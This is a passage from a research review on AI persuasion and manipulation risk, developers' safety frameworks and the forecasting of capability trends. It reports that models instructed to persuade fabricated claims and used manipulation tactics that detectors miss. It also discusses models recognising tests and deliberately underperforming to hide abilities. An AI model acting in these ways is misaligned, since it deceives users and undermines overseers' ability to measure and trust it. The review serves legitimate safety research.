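Talking to a model made little difference unless the researchers had told it to persuade. Warnings and labels helped people notice the promotion. Sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, but that drop could be due to chance. Models told to hide their intent were less persuasive and harder to detect.

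The researchers set the goal, but the models chose most of the tactics. The models praised the sponsored books, tailored the pitch to the reader and occasionally made things up. The tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. Akbulut and colleagues' definition of manipulation includes misrepresenting information to get around someone's reasoning, and some of this behaviour seems to fit. But none of their eight cues covers a flat description of a rival product, so a model could manipulate people while rarely triggering their detector.

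The stakes in this experiment were very low, since only 30% to 39% of participants preferred to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. Salvi and colleagues point out that people kept the book about as often after persuasion as without it, and take this as a sign of real conviction. But it is probably easier to steer people's choice between books they value at less than a dollar than their choice between mortgages or medical treatments.

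The five models did not differ significantly, but only about 80 people talked to each model in each condition, so the study could easily miss a difference of 10 percentage points. The study also doesn't show whether a model would favour a seller without being told to. To test that, researchers could tell the model which books earn the shop more and ask it only to help the customer.

### How developers treat the risk

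Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. A model reaches it if people could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. Google DeepMind still called the threshold exploratory in the April 2026 version. It recommends against very costly security for models that reach the threshold, because it expects the harm to develop relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself.

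Google DeepMind judges whether a model is near its manipulation threshold mainly by how successfully the model changes people's minds, not by how often it tries to manipulate them. In the company's tests, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether or not it was told to persuade. But in an experiment with 610 British participants, the company found no significant difference in success between the two models, and it concluded that neither was close to the level that would trigger an alert. Its report gives no figure for that level.

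Kowal and colleagues object that the experiment was too small to be very reassuring. On one measure, the estimated odds of changing someone's belief more than doubled from the older model to the newer one, but the margins of error were very wide. They think the most likely explanation is that Gemini 3 Pro is more effective. That is a fair reading of the central estimate, but the experiment was too small to establish an increase or rule one out.

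In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework because it judged that persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria for severe harm. It said it would address the risk through rules on political use and by investigating misuse. Kowal and colleagues describe earlier OpenAI tests of whether a model could get another model to donate money or say a particular word. Such tests are easy to repeat on each new model, but they measure influence over a simulated person rather than a real one.

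Anthropic acknowledged the risk of persuasion in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy but left persuasion out of its commitments because it considered the ability too poorly understood. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) does cover harmful manipulation, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

These companies' publications offer little basis for comparing generations of models. Anthropic found in 2024 that persuasiveness varied with scale within model families, but that study measured persuasion in general rather than manipulation. Google DeepMind's comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro is more relevant because it used the same manipulation test for both. However, two models are too few, and the margins of error too wide, to establish a trend. Google DeepMind later stated that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash were below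 every threshold, which doesn't show whether either was more manipulative than its predecessor.

The Attempt to Persuade Evaluation covers more companies and generations, but measures only whether models will follow instructions. Akbulut and colleagues have published their test materials, so other developers could run the same experiments on several generations of their own models. They would need to keep the information cards and instructions the same, because the effect of changing either could be mistaken for a difference between models.

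## Whether present trends allow a forecast

Researchers can forecast some of a language model's benchmark scores from the scores of weaker models. If situational awareness and persuasion followed equally regular trends, developers and governments could prepare for the next models before anyone trained them. But the best forecasting methods have a track record only in areas such as knowledge, reasoning and programming, and the trends in persuasion and in models' ability to recognize tests are based on far fewer models.

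### Forecasting one score from others

Forecasts from compute work poorly across model families because some developers get much more ability than others from the same compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoid this problem by forecasting from general ability instead. Their method uses existing models, so it requires no training.

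One study collected the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. It then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that replaces many related scores with a few summary scores. The first summary score, roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three together explained about 97%.

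Within each model family, the first summary score rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the slopes differed. A tenfold increase in compute added 0.52 to the score in the Llama 2 family and only 0.13 in OPT, an older family from the same company.

The last step relates the summary scores to the task of interest through an S-shaped curve:

predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃))

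Here S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's summary scores, and the researchers estimate a, b₁, b₂ and b₃ from weaker models. If three models have values of −2, 0 and 2 for the sum a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃, their predicted scores are 12%, 50% and 88%.

The researchers fitted such curves to weaker models and used the curves to predict stronger models' scores. The table gives the typical errors, calculated from their published results, on four tasks that other researchers had considered unpredictable.

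| Task | Error when forecasting from compute (points out of 100) | Error when forecasting from summary scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues published predictions for models that did not yet exist. By September they had tested them on 20 new models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and reported that the predictions held up well.

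Ruan and colleagues did not study situational awareness or persuasion, but other researchers have collected some of the data that such a study would need. SimBench scores, which measure how well a model predicts people's answers, correlated at 0.94 with general knowledge and reasoning across eight models. Ruan and colleagues found that 10 to 20 well-chosen models are enough for a useful forecast, and the British conversation experiments covered 17. Researchers could therefore already test whether general benchmark scores predict persuasive effects better than compute does.

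Post-training is the main obstacle to a forecast. Ruan and colleagues worked mostly with models that had only been pre-trained, and left fine-tuning to future work. Two versions of a model with different post-training can differ considerably in persuasiveness, and their benchmark scores may not reflect the difference.

### Forecasting the best attainable score

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) includes the effects of post-training by looking at how the best models perform at each level of pre-training compute. For each of six benchmarks, it uses data from about 7,000 models to estimate the score that only 2% of models with the same pre-training compute exceed. This score follows an S-shaped curve as compute grows. At 10²⁴ operations, it was about 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

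To test whether the limits stayed the same over time, the researchers estimated them from one period's models and checked them against the next period's. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models below the old limit was within two percentage points of the expected 98%. More newer models than expected exceeded the limit in mathematics and, to a lesser extent, in following instructions. The old limits also mostly held for models released up to March 2026, again with mathematics as the main exception.

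These limits are stable only for a fixed amount of compute. In a separate analysis by parameter count, the limit for 13-billion-parameter models rose from 3% to 94% on the mathematics problems between the earliest and latest models. On MMLU-Pro, one of the four stable benchmarks, it rose from 15% to 52%. Developers can train a newer model of the same size on far more text, which takes more compute. Today's limit for a small model is therefore not a reliable guide to what models of that size will be able to do in two years.

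Zhang and colleagues did not test situational awareness or persuasion either. One of their stable benchmarks, MuSR, includes stories in which the model has to work out where a character would look for an object, but this is only a small part of understanding people.

Persuasion may resemble mathematics in how much it gains from post-training. Zhang and colleagues found that post-training added little to scores on knowledge questions and much more to scores in mathematics and instruction following. The British experiments with two versions of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 showed that post-training also affects persuasion. If developers keep finding better post-training methods, the largest persuasive effect attainable with a fixed amount of compute will keep rising.

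### The dispute over sudden abilities

Both methods assume that performance follows a smooth curve. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists apparent exceptions. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. GPT-3, for example, could barely do three-digit addition and subtraction until it reached 13 billion parameters.

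In one example, about self-knowledge, researchers estimated how likely a model's answer was to be correct by asking the model whether the answer was true. This worked better than the usual method only in the largest model tested, which had 52 billion parameters.

Forecasts can also underestimate the effect of scale. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its basic design might be the reason, but Google's PaLM later succeeded with 540 billion parameters and no major change in design.

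In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that many sudden jumps in models' test scores come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a model passes a task only if it gets all ten steps right, and success at one step doesn't affect the others. If the chance of getting each step right is p, the chance of passing is p¹⁰.

| Relative model size | Chance of getting each step right | Chance of passing |
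|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 34.9% |

The chance of getting a step right rises by 10 points with each larger model, but the chance of passing a task stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test with 50 such tasks, each of the two smallest models would probably pass none, and a researcher might conclude that they lacked the ability altogether.

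The same effect may explain part of Gemini 3.1 Pro's sudden success on three of Google DeepMind's situational awareness challenges. If a challenge has four steps, raising the success rate at each step from 60% to 95% raises the pass rate from 13% to 81%.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, scores improved smoothly with size. When they kept the all-or-nothing scoring but used more problems, even the smallest models scored above chance.

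Smoother scoring does not remove every difficulty in forecasting. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that small models could improve at predicting the right answer while their test scores stayed near chance, but they could not predict from this at what model size the scores would rise.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found a further problem with multiple-choice tests. A larger model may give the right answer a higher probability and still get the question wrong, because a wrong answer has become even more likely. For example, the right answer's probability might rise from 20% to 30% while one wrong answer's rises from 10% to 35%. To forecast scores, researchers therefore have to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers too. On one science test, the probability of the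 right answer closely tracked compute for about 90% of questions, but for only about 40% once the researchers compared it with the other choices.

Chance during training can also produce real jumps in ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models that differed only in their random starting values and found that some learned a task while others failed. The share that succeeds can rise smoothly with size even though each model's result is nearly all or nothing. Smoother scoring did not remove this pattern. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports similar randomness over the course of training, in models of up to 410 million parameters. Developers usually train each of their largest models only once, so if those models behave the same way, the best possible forecast for some abilities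 is a probability.

Even without sudden jumps, performance often fails to follow a smooth trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found predictable improvement in only 18 of them (39%). Small changes of method also affected whether a trend appeared. Scores on one common-sense test followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in another that offered fewer answer choices. Another test seemed to show no trend only because the models were too similar in ability.

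More flexible methods can follow some irregular trends. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on the histories of many open models to predict how a new model's scores will change. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve. But the method needs scores from multiple points in a model's training, and measuring persuasion at each point would require a new experiment on people.

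Researchers usually measure persuasion as an average change on a scale from 0 to 100, so all-or-nothing scoring is less of a problem. However, a small, steady rise in persuasive effect could still have sudden consequences. It might change nothing for years and then decide a close vote.

### When the score is not the ability

A forecast of a test score is useful only if the test measures the intended ability. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers were too quick to see human traits in animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory. Summerfield and colleagues see a risk of the same mistakes in AI research, where a test may be named after an ability it does not measure.

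This criticism applies strongly to test recognition. If a probe responds to the layout of benchmark questions, a perfect forecast of its score would show how strongly future models will react to layout, but little about whether they will recognise a realistic test. Persuasion experiments are less open to this criticism because they record changes in what people report believing, though those changes may not last or affect behaviour.

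Forecasts could also be wrong if models recognise tests and hold back. Suppose a model's true persuasive effect rises from 10 to 12 pp between generations, but the newer model recognises a quarter of the conversations as tests and makes no effort in those. Its measured effect is 0.75 × 12 = 9 pp, so it appears less persuasive than the older model. This distortion would grow as models got better at recognising tests, so past results would be a poor guide to its size. No persuasion study has found a model holding back in this way, but *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* gives the concealment of dangerous abilities as a main reason for studying test recognition.

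### Extending the persuasion trend

The British conversation experiments allow a simple extrapolation. If persuasion rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in compute, a hundredfold increase adds twice that amount.

| Models used to estimate the trend | Gain per tenfold increase (pp) | Projected gain for a hundredfold increase (pp) | 95% interval for the projection |
|---|---|---|---|
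| All | 1.59 | 3.2 | 2.1 to 4.3 |
| Identical chat training | 1.83 | 3.7 | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Developers' own training | 0.32 | 0.6 | −2.4 to 3.7 |

Hackenburg and colleagues use the first row and note that the projected gain is smaller than the 3.5 pp difference between two versions of GPT-4o with the same estimated compute. Without the reward model, that difference is 3.1 pp, so it is fairer to call it about equal to the projected gain.

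If the compute used to train leading models grew fourfold each year, the first row would imply a gain of about 1 percentage point a year. But compute doesn't always grow that steadily, and GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

The intervals in the table also assume that the straight line continues far beyond the data. The largest identically trained model used about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A model trained with a hundred times as many operations as Grok-3, the largest model in the study, would use more than a thousand times that number.

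Leaving out the largest models and predicting their effects from the smaller ones tests how risky such an extrapolation is. A straight line through the eight smaller, identically trained models predicts an effect of 8.5 pp for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 10.4 pp for the 405-billion-parameter one. The measured effects were 7.95 and 8.70 pp, so the first forecast was close but the second was 1.7 pp too high. With only eight models, an error of that size could be due to chance, but it would also fit a curve that is levelling off.

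### Extending the test recognition trend

The reported power law for test recognition must break down at some model size, because a probe's AUROC can never be more than 0.5 away from 0.5.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* gives no exponent, so any calculation needs an assumed one. The probe that Nguyen and colleagues built for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached an AUROC of 0.816, a distance of 0.316. If the distance grows in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power α, it reaches 0.5 at

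70 billion × (0.5 ÷ 0.316)^(1/α) parameters.

| Assumed exponent α | Size at which the probe would be perfect |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.9 trillion parameters |
| 0.2 | 690 billion |
| 0.3 | 320 billion |

The law has to bend before the model size at which it predicts a perfect probe, and that size depends heavily on the exponent. Estimating the exponent from a single model family doesn't help much. In the Gemma 3 family, the distance was 0.11 for the model with 1 billion parameters and 0.29 for the one with 12 billion, which gives an exponent of about 0.39. The probe would then be perfect at roughly 50 billion parameters, which is smaller than the largest model in the original study.

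An S-shaped curve for AUROC would avoid this impossible result. Researchers could also measure the gap between the average scores of test prompts and real prompts in standard deviations, which has no upper limit. Neither change would help with families such as Qwen 2.5, where Manek found that the signal went up and down as the models got larger.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Few people have made dated forecasts about these abilities, and most of those forecasts are too vague to score. In October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", as Lee (2023) reported in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. Less than three years later, AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers in typed conversations, which partly supports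 the forecast. But AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when it had to write at their speed, and nobody has shown a similar advantage in speech or in long relationships. Altman gave no date and did not define "superhuman", so people can reasonably disagree about whether the forecast has come true.

Hackenburg and colleagues forecast more specifically in July 2025 that the persuasive power of near-future AI would probably come more from post-training and prompting than from larger models. The experiments of the following year fit this forecast fairly well. Newer models were at most modestly more persuasive than their predecessors, and changing GPT-5's instructions made a larger difference than any change of model generation. However, these results do not test the predicted gain of 1.59 percentage points, because the developers did not publish the newer models' compute or hold post-training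 constant.

The forecast for test recognition did worse. In September 2025, Chaudhary and colleagues proposed using their power law to predict the behaviour of larger models in general. Within a year, other researchers had found model families that didn't follow it, although the test-recognition signal did rise with size in instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models.

Trends in what models will attempt can reverse even faster. When Kowal and colleagues repeated their test of attempts to persuade people on extreme topics, GPT and Claude models had improved, but Gemini had become much worse. A forecast for Gemini based on the GPT and Claude trend would have been wrong about the direction of change.

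The forecast that Ruan and colleagues published in May 2024 was much easier to check than these forecasts. It gave exact curves for named tasks and a date for comparing them with new models. Nobody has yet published a forecast of that kind for persuasion or situational awareness.

### What would make forecasts better

Researchers could start by giving models of many sizes the same post-training, as in the British experiments, but setting the largest ones aside. Before testing each of those, they would publish a predicted effect and a margin of error. Giving models of every size two or three kinds of post-training would also show whether larger models gain more from it.

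Such a study needs about 2,500 participants per model to detect a difference of 1.59 pp between two models, if changes in people's ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. Choosing the models carefully would reduce the amount of testing. Zhang and colleagues recovered nearly the same limits with about 20% of the full testing budget by choosing models spread across the whole range of compute.

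To follow progress over several years, researchers should include one unchanged model in every round of experiments. Otherwise, changes in participants, political issues or public attitudes to AI could be mistaken for changes in the models. Suppose the reference model's effect falls from 8 to 6 percentage points between two rounds, while the newest model in each round has an effect of 10 points. The newest model's lead has grown from 2 to 4 points, although its raw score is the same. Grok 4 unintentionally served as the reference model in the two American experiments of 2025. An open-weight model would be better because anyone can keep an exact copy of it, whereas a company can alter or withdraw a model it hosts.

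For situational awareness, researchers could score each step of a challenge as well as the final result, which would reveal gradual progress before a model first passes. Tests of whether models recognise an evaluation need new prompts in each round, since models may have seen the old ones in training. They also need some old prompts that have been kept private, so that the rounds remain comparable, and ordinary conversations laid out like the tests. Without those conversations, a rising score could mean only that newer models are better at recognising a benchmark's layout.
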